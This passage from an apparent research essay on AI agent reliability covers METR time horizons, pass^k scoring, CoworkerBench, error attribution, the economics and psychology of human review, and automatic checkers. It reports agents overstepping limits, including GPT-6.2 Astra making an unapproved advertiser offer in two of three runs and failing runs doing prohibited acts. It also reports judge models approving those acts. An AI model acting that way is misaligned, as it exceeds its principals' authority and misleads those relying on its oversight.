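Even the 80 percent horizon is disputed. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, says the term could mean the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it succeeds on 80 percent of attempts at randomly chosen tasks of that length. The second is shorter because some tasks are far harder than others of the same length, and it is the one that matters to a user who can't tell in advance how hard a task will be. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis estimated about 110 minutes under the first definition and about 5 under the second, while METR's estimate was 42. METR researchers replied that their curve already comes close to the second definition because it pools all attempts at tasks of each length. A statistician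 who works with METR had built a similar model and got estimates about twice as long as METR's.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Their curves, which allow for this, predicted success on unseen tasks better than the version of METR's curve that they used as a baseline. Where success barely changes with task length, a small error in the success rate becomes a large error in the horizon, so GPT-5's 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes is probably much less precise than it looks. Individual estimates of the 50 percent horizon can also be imprecise. *how to game the metr plot* gives Claude Opus 4.5's as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

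#### Why the risk seems to fall

Ord pointed out in the original paper that mixing easy and hard tasks can produce a falling risk even if agents don't get more careful as they work, just as mixing easy and hard prompts can for long answers. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 8 hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the rest. It completes 84 percent of the easy two-hour tasks and 6 percent of the hard ones, or 45 percent overall. Under constant risk, doubling the length squares the success rate, so we would expect 20 percent at four hours. The mix gives 36 percent, even though the risk is constant within each task.

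The same effect could explain part of the difference between AI and people. In METR's data, people completed about half of tasks that take 1.5 hours and more than a fifth of 12-hour tasks. If their risk of failure had stayed constant throughout a task, they would have completed only 0.4 percent of the 12-hour tasks. People may be better at fixing their mistakes, but METR also combined people of different abilities into one curve.

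### Very long runs

Sinha and colleagues' experiments with long sums suggest that the risk of error rises as a task goes on, at least for models that don't reason in writing first. Those models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. An agent usually works with a record of everything it has done so far, so it is exposed to the same problem.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 tasks that take a person anywhere from under five minutes to more than two hours, and gave partial credit for completed subtasks. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Risk therefore doesn't grow with task length at the same rate in every field, and a half-life estimated from software tasks may not hold for document processing.

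Some runs ended in what Khanal and colleagues call a meltdown, in which an agent that has been making progress starts switching between tools in a disorganized way. This happened in up to 19 percent of runs for some models. Giving agents a memory of earlier events did not improve long runs for any of the ten models and made them worse for some.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used the small model GPT-4.1-mini to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each move went to a fresh copy of the model that was given only the current position, the previous move and a strategy for the puzzle, because a longer history could contain mistakes. The system discarded answers that were malformed or unusually long, since these were more likely to be wrong. It kept requesting answers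 until one led every other by a set number of votes, and then made that move.

If each vote is right with probability *p*, there is only one competing wrong answer and errors are independent, the right answer reaches a lead of *k* votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

A model that is right 99.8 percent of the time would make about 2,100 errors in the full puzzle without voting. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, a wrong answer wins about 8 times in a billion, and the whole run is correct 99 percent of the time. If the model is right only 99 percent of the time, a lead of three gives a perfect run only about a third of the time, but a lead of four brings that back to 99 percent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so fairly few extra votes can overcome the exponential decay in the chance of a perfect run.

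This depends on steps small enough for a program to compare the answers, and on the model being right more often than it makes any particular mistake. The puzzle meets both conditions and has a known strategy, but office work often meets neither condition. A system could at least hold a vote before sending each email, since sending is irreversible. But GPT-6.2 Astra made the unapproved offer in two of its three runs, so a majority vote among those runs would have sent it.

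### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Voting and retrying make sense only when a failed attempt does little harm. The same is true of *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A programmer can generate ten versions of a function, run the tests and keep one that passes. But an agent handling a customer's account can't send ten emails and keep the best one, because the customer receives all of them.

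Yao and colleagues introduced *pass^k* in τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of customer-service agents. It is the probability that all *k* attempts at the same task succeed. To estimate it, suppose an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the estimates for that task are

- pass^k: C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)
- pass@k: 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

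The evaluator then averages over tasks. The first formula, pass^*k*, gives the share of possible groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt succeeded. With four successes in five attempts, C(4, 3) is 4 and C(5, 3) is 10, so pass^3 is 40 percent, while pass@3 is 100 percent. Cubing the observed success rate of 80 percent would give 51 percent, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

The probability that all parts of one output are right is different from pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. A single attempt at a 40-claim memo succeeds if all 40 claims are correct. Pass^3 is the probability that the agent would write three sound memos in a row from the same instructions. The usable rate corresponds to pass@1, the success rate on one attempt. Consistency also matters when the agent will do the same job repeatedly, and researchers at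 Princeton have proposed measuring it separately from other aspects of reliability.

#### CoworkerBench results

CoworkerBench has 100 tasks set in 60 occupations. A run passes only if it meets every requirement, and tasks have between five and six requirements on average. The technical work is deliberately easy, so the difficulty lies in knowing whose approval to get, what to keep confidential and when to wait.

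GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, had the best results of the 11 models. It solved 68.2 percent of tasks on a single run. On the 94 tasks for which it had three graded runs, it solved 84.0 percent at least once and 50.0 percent all three times. The 95 percent interval for the last figure is wide, from 40.4 to 59.6 percent, because there were so few tasks.

Barres and colleagues emphasize pass^3 because a deployed agent "has one workday to get right, not the best of three". This is a good argument against pass@3, but it supports the single-run figure of 68.2 percent at least as well as the pass^3 figure of 50.0 percent. The pass^3 figure is the right one for a recurring task.

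If every task had the same 68.2 percent chance of success, Astra would have solved only 32 percent of them in all three runs (0.682³ is 0.317) and 97 percent at least once. The actual figures were 50 and 84 percent, because failures concentrate on particular tasks. Astra solved 47 of the 94 tasks every time, 32 inconsistently and 15 never. Tasks that the agent always or never solves contribute the same amount to pass^3 as to the single-run success rate, so only the inconsistent ones make pass^3 lower. Whenever success rates differ between tasks, pass^3 is therefore higher than the cube of the average success rate.

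In other tests too, an agent's repeated runs at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Khanal and colleagues recount that GPT-4o succeeded on 61 percent of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, and on all eight attempts about 25 percent of the time. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, the second figure would have been 2 percent. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent given the task's length.

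A user therefore learns more from trying an agent several times on a recurring task than from its average score. But three successes don't prove that a task is safe to delegate. An agent with an 80 percent chance of success on a task will pass three times in a row about half the time, so more runs would probably produce failures on some of Astra's 47 tasks.

#### What went wrong in the inconsistent runs

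In 16 of the 32 tasks that Astra solved inconsistently, a failing run did something the task prohibited, as in the advertiser case. A later success in those tasks would not necessarily make up for the failure.

Prohibited acts were also harder to reduce than omissions. When Barres and colleagues gave nine models more time to reason, omissions fell by 30 percent but prohibited acts fell by only 10 percent. Across all 11 models, agents met 92.8 percent of the technical requirements and 61.3 percent of those on discretion and fairness. On tasks with both technical and organizational requirements, the three strongest configurations did all the technical work correctly in 79 percent of their failed runs.

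The benchmark probably understates how well agents would do on an ordinary day, because the researchers accepted only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. Professionals working alone also struggled, fully passing 6.2 percent of their workdays, though they had to learn an unfamiliar company on a clock that ran eight times faster than real time. On the other hand, the AI grader made few errors on the runs that people reviewed, and in each one it was too lenient.

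### Finding the decisive error

Once a run has failed, someone has to work out which action caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the conference example, the decisive error is the wrong date in the notes, even though the damage shows up in the hotel booking and the invitations.

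The Who&When dataset contains annotated failures from 127 multi-agent AI systems. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2 percent. Part of the difficulty is that a step counts as decisive only if correcting it would have made the run succeed, and confirming this requires making the correction and rerunning everything after it.

Later methods use this reasoning explicitly. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has a model propose a cause and the smallest correction, then predict what would have happened next. It found the faulty step in 47 percent of failures from automatically built systems and 29 percent from hand-built ones, compared with 17 and 12 percent for its baseline. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model on runs with planted errors and on failed runs that its developers had corrected and replayed. That model did better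 than much larger general models. These results all predate the current models, and even the better methods pointed to the wrong step more often than not.

Finding the error is much easier when the evaluator has specified in advance what to look for. CoworkerBench's grader, the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had a list of requirements for each task, and its verdicts matched the reviewers' consensus on 97.8 percent of the requirements. Barres and colleagues then asked five models to read 446 runs without the list and decide whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five objected to only 22 to 38 percent of the runs that the grader had marked as failures.

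When these models accepted a failed run, they usually did not identify the mistake as a problem. On requirements that human reviewers had consistently rated fair, the models never mentioned the lapse in 47 percent of cases, described the act and approved of it in 39 percent, and identified it as a problem in 14 percent. In all 30 readings of Astra's two failed advertiser runs, the models approved the agent's work, and in 19 they specifically defended the offer.

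## What it costs people to find the defect

A person who reviews an AI-written document has the same problem as the models that read agent runs without a list of requirements. Something may be wrong, but the reviewer doesn't know what or where. If a colleague warned them about the profit figure in the due-diligence memo, they could check it against the accounts in five minutes. Without that warning, they have to check all 40 claims, which takes more than three hours at the same pace.

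The reviewer also can't tell when to stop. If they knew the memo contained exactly one error, they could stop once they found it, after about 20 claims on average. In practice they have to keep going, because there may be a second error, and finding no errors doesn't prove there are none. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026, republished by the Kansas Press Association), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, writes that people generally know when something they are creating is finished, or at least good enough, but that it is less obvious when they have checked enough. She uses the term *verification burden* for the time and mental energy people spend deciding whether AI output is accurate and appropriate.

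A sound memo takes as long to check as a defective one. If one memo in 20 has a fatal defect and each takes 200 minutes to check, the reviewer spends 67 hours for every defective memo in the pile. If they notice only 70 percent of the defects, they spend 95 hours for every one they find.

### When review pays

Suppose a building firm uses an AI system to write price quotes for customers. Whether someone should review the quotes before they go out depends on five quantities:

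- *p*, the probability that a quote contains a fatal defect (here a rate per output, not per unit)
- *d*, the detection rate, or the share of real defects that the reviewer finds
- *L*, the loss if a defective quote reaches a customer
- *r*, the cost of repairing a defect that the reviewer has found
- *c*, the cost of reviewing one quote.

Without review, the firm loses *pL* per quote on average. With review, it pays *c* for every quote, *r* for each defect the reviewer finds and *L* for each one they miss, which adds up to *c* + *pdr* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Review is therefore worthwhile when

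*pd*(*L* − *r*) > *c*.

Suppose the reviewer finds 70 percent of defects, a defective quote costs the firm $5,000, a repair costs $100 and a review costs $150. The result depends on how often the AI system makes a fatal mistake:

| | *p* = 5% | *p* = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected savings from review | $171.50 | $102.90 |
| Cost of review | $150.00 | $150.00 |
| Total cost per quote with review | $228.50 | $197.10 |
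| Total cost per quote without review | $250.00 | $150.00 |
| Defective quotes reaching customers, with review | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Defective quotes reaching customers, without review | 5% | 3% |

The review breaks even at a defect rate of about 4.4 percent. At 3 percent, the firm should skip the review, even though it will lose an average of $150 per quote.

A better AI system can therefore lead to more defective quotes reaching customers. If the defect rate falls from 5 to 3 percent and the firm sensibly stops reviewing, its cost per quote falls from $228.50 to $150, but the share of customers who get a defective quote doubles from 1.5 to 3 percent. The firm's saving may not leave customers better off, because *L* includes only the firm's own losses.

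When an error would be very expensive, review can be worthwhile even if such errors are rare. The wrong profit figure in the due-diligence memo cost the buyer $16 million. With the same detection rate, spending $10,000 to review each such memo would pay for itself if more than about one in 1,100 contained an error that expensive.

A reviewer can use the same rule to decide when to stop. If *p* is 5 percent and the first review finds nothing, the chance that the quote is defective falls to 1.6 percent. An equally good second review would cost $150 and save about $53 on average. It would save less if the second reviewer tended to overlook the same things as the first.

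Reviewing some quotes can be worthwhile even when the average defect rate is below the break-even point. Suppose a fifth of the quotes are for complicated jobs and have an 11 percent defect rate, while the rest have a 1 percent rate. The average is 3 percent, but reviewing a complicated quote saves $377, far more than the review costs. Clustered defects are therefore easier to deal with if the firm can tell in advance which quotes are risky.

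Reviewers sometimes flag sound work, and the time they spend investigating it belongs in *c*. They also don't always fix the defects they find. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to correct a mistake if the correction took more work. For the rule to hold, *d* should count only the defects that reviewers find and fix.

### Compared with doing the work by hand

Reviewing a quote can be worth the cost and still leave the firm worse off than if a person had written it. The expected cost of having a person write the quote is *h* + *qL*, where *h* is the cost of their time, *q* is the probability that they make a fatal mistake, and *L* is the loss from that mistake.

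Suppose prompting and running the AI system costs $20. With a 5 percent defect rate and a review, an AI-written quote then costs $248.50 in total. For a complicated job, an estimator might spend six hours at $100 an hour and make a fatal mistake 3 percent of the time, for a total of $750, so AI with review is much cheaper. But for a simple job that the estimator can price in an hour and a half, with a fatal mistake 1 percent of the time, the total is $200. The AI system saves no time on the simple job because checking its quote takes as long as writing one.

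This comparison needs *q* because human work also contains errors. About a third of the students' spreadsheets in Panko and Sprague's experiment were wrong, and METR's maintainers would have sent back about a third of the human-written code that their projects had already accepted. Human work may therefore need a review too, although the writer of a document usually has some idea which parts were guesswork.

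Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that AI often has negligible net value for lawyers. Their duties of honesty to the court require them to verify AI output by hand, and Yuvaraj expects this work to grow in line with the time AI saves. The argument rests on these duties and on cases where courts reprimanded lawyers, without measurements of lawyers' time. It seems right for tasks where checking means redoing the work, such as reading a long judgment to confirm a summary of it, but too pessimistic for tasks where an answer is hard to find and easy to check. If AI finds a useful precedent that would have taken a lawyer a day to find, the lawyer may need only half an hour to read it.

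### How many defects people find

The assumed detection rate of 70 percent is close to what people achieve when they read carefully. Software teams have long used *code inspection*, reading a program line by line to look for defects. In 1999 Panko adapted the method to spreadsheets and asked students to inspect one that contained planted errors. Students working alone found 63 percent of the errors, and groups of three found 83 percent. If each group member had independently had a 63 percent chance of finding any given error, the groups would have found 95 percent. Some errors were probably hard for everyone, which limits how much extra reviewers can help.

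Those students knew the spreadsheet contained errors. A reviewer of good AI output mostly sees sound work, and research on visual search suggests that this makes people worse at finding the exceptions. In a 2005 study, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for target objects in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

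Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, got a similar result when they asked people to find a tool among other objects. The miss rate rose from 10 percent when half the pictures had a tool to 31 percent when 2 percent did. But a second group, who could press a key to change their previous answer, missed only 4 and 10 percent in the same two conditions. Many of the people who missed a rare target had apparently seen it but answered "no" too quickly out of habit.

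That remedy is less likely to help people who read documents, because they rarely decide within three seconds. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty answers explain the errors of radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. They also cited a radiology study that found no significant effect of prevalence. But later studies have found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

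Boredom could also explain why people miss defects in documents. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked them whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed targets more often when 10 percent of the displays had one than when 50 percent did. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of this difference. Someone reading their fortieth defect-free memo of the week probably has the same trouble concentrating.

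People can also overlook a rare type of defect even when other defects are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. By analogy, a reviewer who often corrects dates and company names in AI-written memos may still miss a one-off insurance payment that the system counted as income.

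If the detection rate falls as AI systems improve, review loses value because there are fewer defects to find and reviewers find a smaller share of them. At a 5 percent defect rate, the building firm's review is worthwhile only if the reviewer finds at least 61 percent of the defects. If the reviewer finds 60 percent, the expected savings fall to $147, just below the cost of the review. But better systems still reduce the number of defects that get through. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people without the correction key missed a target in 5 percent of all pictures when targets were common and in 0.6 percent when they were rare. The number of missed targets fell by a factor of eight, while the prevalence of targets fell by a factor of 25.

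All this evidence comes from people looking at pictures for seconds. The effect could be much larger or smaller when people read a contract.

#### Keeping reviewers alert

The low-prevalence effect has proved hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several attempts that failed, including making people wait before they answer, filming them as they search, and using an eye tracker to show them which areas they haven't looked at. Having two people search the same picture has given mixed results.

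Planting extra targets works better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10 percent of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, raised the share of ordinary targets that the students found, without a noticeable rise in false alarms. But when people had to look for two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. *Threat image projection*, which many countries require for baggage screening, uses the same idea by inserting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of bags.

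The building firm could likewise plant errors in some of its quotes, as long as someone reliably removed them afterwards. This would also let it measure *d*, which it otherwise has to guess. The planted errors would have to resemble the system's real ones, and checking them takes time. If one planted quote for every five real ones raises the cost of review by a fifth, the detection rate has to rise from 70 to about 82 percent to make up for it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve detection over having two people read each scan, so a second reader may do just as well where an organization can afford one.

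Some remedies only make people more willing to report a defect. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, had people without medical training look for cancers in mammograms. They falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40 percent of the cancers when most people missed 20 percent. These participants missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback but raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not measurably improve. In a separate experiment, emphasizing the medical importance of the task also reduced misses. A firm could similarly tell reviewers, truthfully, what harm a missed defect would cause.

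### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces without checking it enough, even when there is evidence that it is wrong. If people have this bias, they will find a smaller share of the defects in AI-written work than in the same work written by a person.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tests whether experts correct an error differently when it is attributed to an AI system. The study showed education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient, and labelled the score as coming from a person or an AI system. The work and the error were the same under both labels, so any difference in how far the experts corrected the score must come from the label.

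Silicon Canals, a news site, reports that 1,339 working teachers in Greece took part in the test. In its example, ticks next to four of the five parts of an answer show that the work is worth eight points, but the score is five. The test is fairly easy because a teacher can find the error just by adding up the marks, while a reviewer of a memo usually has to look outside the document. The paper's title implies that experts can still let such errors stand. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), one of the researchers says that people tend to assume human oversight works, without testing it.

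Other experiments show that people don't always trust AI too much. In an online experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people checked facts with the help of an AI system's predictions. They generally gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment, but they also put in less effort when the system's prediction was confident.

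People can make both mistakes because each happens at a different stage. They tend to stick to a view they have already formed, but they may not do the work of forming one if the machine's answer sounds confident. A reviewer of a long AI-written document usually has no prior view about each claim, so skipping that work is probably the bigger danger. The danger is greater because AI systems tend to state right and wrong claims with equal confidence.

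People can also fail to benefit from an AI system that has useful information. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), professional radiologists did no better on average when they saw an AI system's predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading even though both drew on the same evidence. An organization that pairs a human reviewer with an AI system therefore can't assume the pair will do better than either alone.

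Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the concern that people may stop checking facts as AI becomes more accurate. The decision rule implies that they should stop when a mistake would do little harm. The danger is that they will also stop when a mistake would do serious harm, because a reviewer can use a year of good drafts to estimate *p* but not *L*.

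### How much time checking takes

A reviewer can miss defects or take too long, and a study that measures one may reveal little about the other. The best-known evidence on time is METR's randomized trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools on each task.

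Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39 percent, and machine learning experts 38 percent.

Checking AI output was only part of the extra work in METR's trial. Screen recordings of 44 tasks where AI was allowed show that developers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that share would be about 11 minutes, and the task would still have taken 108 minutes without it. Feigh cites the trial as a case in which tasks took longer once they included a verification step, but METR did not add such a step.

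Developers spent some of the remaining time writing prompts and waiting for answers. They also lost time to low reliability, and the 9 percent may not include all of it. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's code suggestions, and often tested or modified a suggestion before rejecting it. One developer wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted the result and wrote the code without AI. Three-quarters of the developers reported reading every line the AI wrote.

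The trial provides less evidence on missed defects. The quality of the finished changes looked similar with and without AI. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes making corrections after a colleague's review when they had used AI and 9 minutes when they had not, but the difference was not statistically significant. These developers said they submitted only high-quality work, so AI's mistakes seem to have taken up their time without lowering the quality of what they submitted. Less careful developers might have finished faster and let more defects through.

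Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing from this setting. The developers knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were also large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. AI could save a lot of time on a small new project or in unfamiliar code.

#### The follow-up

The tools in that trial, mainly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are now far out of date. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had shortened tasks by an estimated 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones. The confidence intervals were wide, from 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer for the returning developers and from 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer for the new ones.

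METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment therefore left out many of the tasks where AI saves the most time. Lower pay probably also discouraged some people from taking part, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks it likely that AI was saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much.

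The developers in the first trial thought AI made them faster when it made them slower, so reluctance to work without it doesn't prove that it saves much time. Much better tools have probably since turned that slowdown into a gain for many developers. If so, checking now takes up a larger share of their time. Suppose writing a change used to take 90 minutes and checking it took 10. If AI cuts the writing to 10 minutes and the checking doubles to 20, the job takes 30 minutes instead of 100, but two-thirds of that is checking.

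#### Surveys and company data

Many claims about time saved or lost rely on people's own estimates, and METR's first trial shows how misleading these can be. METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They put the gain in the value of their work lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier finding, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

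Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* cites an estimate from the accounting-software company Sage that people spend perhaps 15 or more hours a week verifying information and correcting errors. A survey can't show how much of that time they would have spent checking the same work without AI. The article also describes checking time that the decision rule can miss. If someone passes on an AI draft without checking it, a colleague has to check it, which offsets part of the time the sender saved.

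Data from software tools don't depend on people's memories but have other problems. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering teams. Individual developers got more done as their teams adopted AI, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than their output.

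If that is right, reviewers are spending more effort and missing more defects. But the data compare teams over time without a control group, so more bugs per developer could mean more code per developer. A rise in incidents per change is harder to dismiss, although teams might have started making larger changes or recording incidents more carefully.

### Aids for reviewers

A useful aid raises the detection rate or cuts review time. An aid can also make people more confident in a document without doing either, which may lead them to check less. Many of the experiments measure whether people check or what they believe, not whether they find the error.

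#### Highlighting doubtful passages

Some systems mark the claims they are least sure of. *Keeping Agents Honest* (Asisof, Sou and Nißen, 2026) argues that cues such as "I'm not sure…" motivate users to verify a response. That is plausible for passages with such cues. But fact-checkers in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's experiment put in less effort when the AI system was confident, so reviewers might skim unmarked passages.

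Suppose a reviewer finds 70 percent of defects in a plain document. With highlighting, they find 90 percent of defects in highlighted passages and 40 percent elsewhere. Highlighting then raises the overall detection rate only if more than 60 percent of the defects are in highlighted passages. Below that point, it could still be worthwhile if it saved enough time. In the due-diligence memo, though, the system had no basis for highlighting its profit figure, because the numbers behind it were real.

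#### Linking claims to sources

A link next to each claim can make checking faster because the reviewer doesn't have to search for the evidence. This helps only if people follow the links. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) tested which features of an AI search engine's answers make people want to verify them. Cues meant to encourage checking did not make it more likely, and highly credible sources made it less likely. People were more inclined to check when they already doubted the content.

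A reputable source may reassure people who never open it. This is reasonable if the source supports the claim, but AI systems don't always represent their sources correctly. Academic researchers interviewed for *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, by Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), encountered missing sources and answers that didn't match the source. Links also don't show what an answer left out.

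People who do check seem to become more sceptical. *Chat but Verify* tested 477 people with an AI assistant that gave false information and an option to verify it. A conversational style made people trust the assistant more, while using the option made them find the false information less credible. But the experiment measured belief in false statements, so an aid that made people doubt everything would produce the same result, and would waste a reviewer's time on sound claims.

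#### Explanations

An explanation of how an AI system reached its answer can make a reviewer more likely to miss an error. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested this with 257 medical students, who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI advice. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong.

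If those effects stayed the same for a system that was right 95 percent of the time, explanations would raise average accuracy by about 3.9 points. But they would make reviewers less accurate on the other 5 percent, the cases reviewers are there to catch. An evaluator who looked only at the average would miss this. Feigh describes a study in which seeing an AI system's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones, where they needed the help most.

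#### Smaller deliverables

Another suggestion is to have the AI system deliver work in smaller pieces, with a review after each one. Splitting a 40-claim memo into four parts leaves the same number of claims to check and makes defects rarer in each part. If 5 percent of whole memos have a fatal defect and the risk is spread evenly, only about 1.3 percent of the quarters do, which might make reviewers less alert. The closest experimental evidence is a study cited by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, in which people saw each picture in two halves, one after the other. The low-prevalence effect was no smaller.

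Reviewing smaller pieces has a clearer advantage when later work builds on earlier work. If the reviewer corrects the profit figure before the system uses it to calculate a valuation and a loan, they fix one number instead of three. This lowers the cost of repair, *r*, even if the detection rate stays the same. Early correction matters most for agents, whose next step might be to send the quote to the customer. But the reviewer still has to read the assembled document, because four sound parts can contradict one another.

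## Automatic checkers and what they can guarantee

An automatic checker can go through every claim in every memo, including the fortieth defect-free memo of the week, for much less than a human reviewer would cost. What a pass is worth depends on the kind of checker:

| Kind of checker | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | Every step follows, so the formal statement holds | The formal statement may not be the intended one |
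| Executable test | The program gave the expected result for the inputs tested | Its behaviour on any other input |
| Rule check | The output satisfies a written rule, such as that a column adds up to its total | Any error the rule doesn't cover |
| Source matching | A chosen source supports the claim | The source may be wrong, or the output may leave something out |
| Model judgment | An AI model found no error | Anything the model overlooks or misunderstands |

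A formal proof checker gives the strongest assurance. According to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a program can check formal proofs because each step has exactly one meaning and because the proof consists of units that state their premises and conclusions, which lets the program check each unit separately.

When a proof checker accepts a proof, the result applies only to the formal statement, which may not match the intended theorem. Suppose someone wants to prove that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, but mistakenly writes that some whole number above 1 has one. The checker will correctly accept a one-line proof about the number 2. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, although the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

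The profit figure in the due-diligence memo could pass three of the other checks. A rule check would find that the income adds up to the stated total. Source matching would find the $2 million insurance payment in the accounts. A test of the valuation formula would confirm that eight times $12 million is $96 million. Unless someone had written a rule about one-off payments, the buyer would need a person or an AI model to judge whether the payment counts as ordinary income.

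### Why most flags can be false

A checker that relies on judgment misses some defects and flags some sound claims. Suppose one has a detection rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 3 percent, and 1 percent of claims are defective. In 250 memos of 40 claims each, it would give these results:

| | Defective claims | Sound claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 297 | 377 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,603 | 9,623 |
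| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 21 percent of the flagged claims are defective. If *p* is the share of claims that are defective, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The checker is still useful. At five minutes per claim, a reviewer could check the 377 flagged claims in 31 hours, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000. Checking only the flagged claims takes about 24 minutes for each real defect found. However, a reviewer who keeps finding false alarms may start to dismiss flags without looking properly.

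The checker found 80 of the 100 defects in the memos. If the reviewer fixes all 80 and defects are independent, the share of usable memos rises from 67 to 92 percent. For that share to reach 95 percent, the checker would have to find at least 87 percent of the defects.

Automatically rejecting every flagged memo would be much worse. A memo with no defects has 40 chances to trigger a false alarm, so this policy would reject about 70 percent of sound memos.

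Reducing false alarms increases the share of correct flags more than finding more defects does. With a false alarm rate of 1.5 percent, 35 percent of flags would be correct, compared with 25 percent with perfect detection and the original false alarm rate. If the AI system that writes the memos improves and only 0.1 percent of claims are defective, the share of correct flags falls to 2.6 percent. Researchers often test checkers, like image defect detectors, on sets with far more defects than this, which makes the flags look more reliable than they would be in use.

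### The first wrong step

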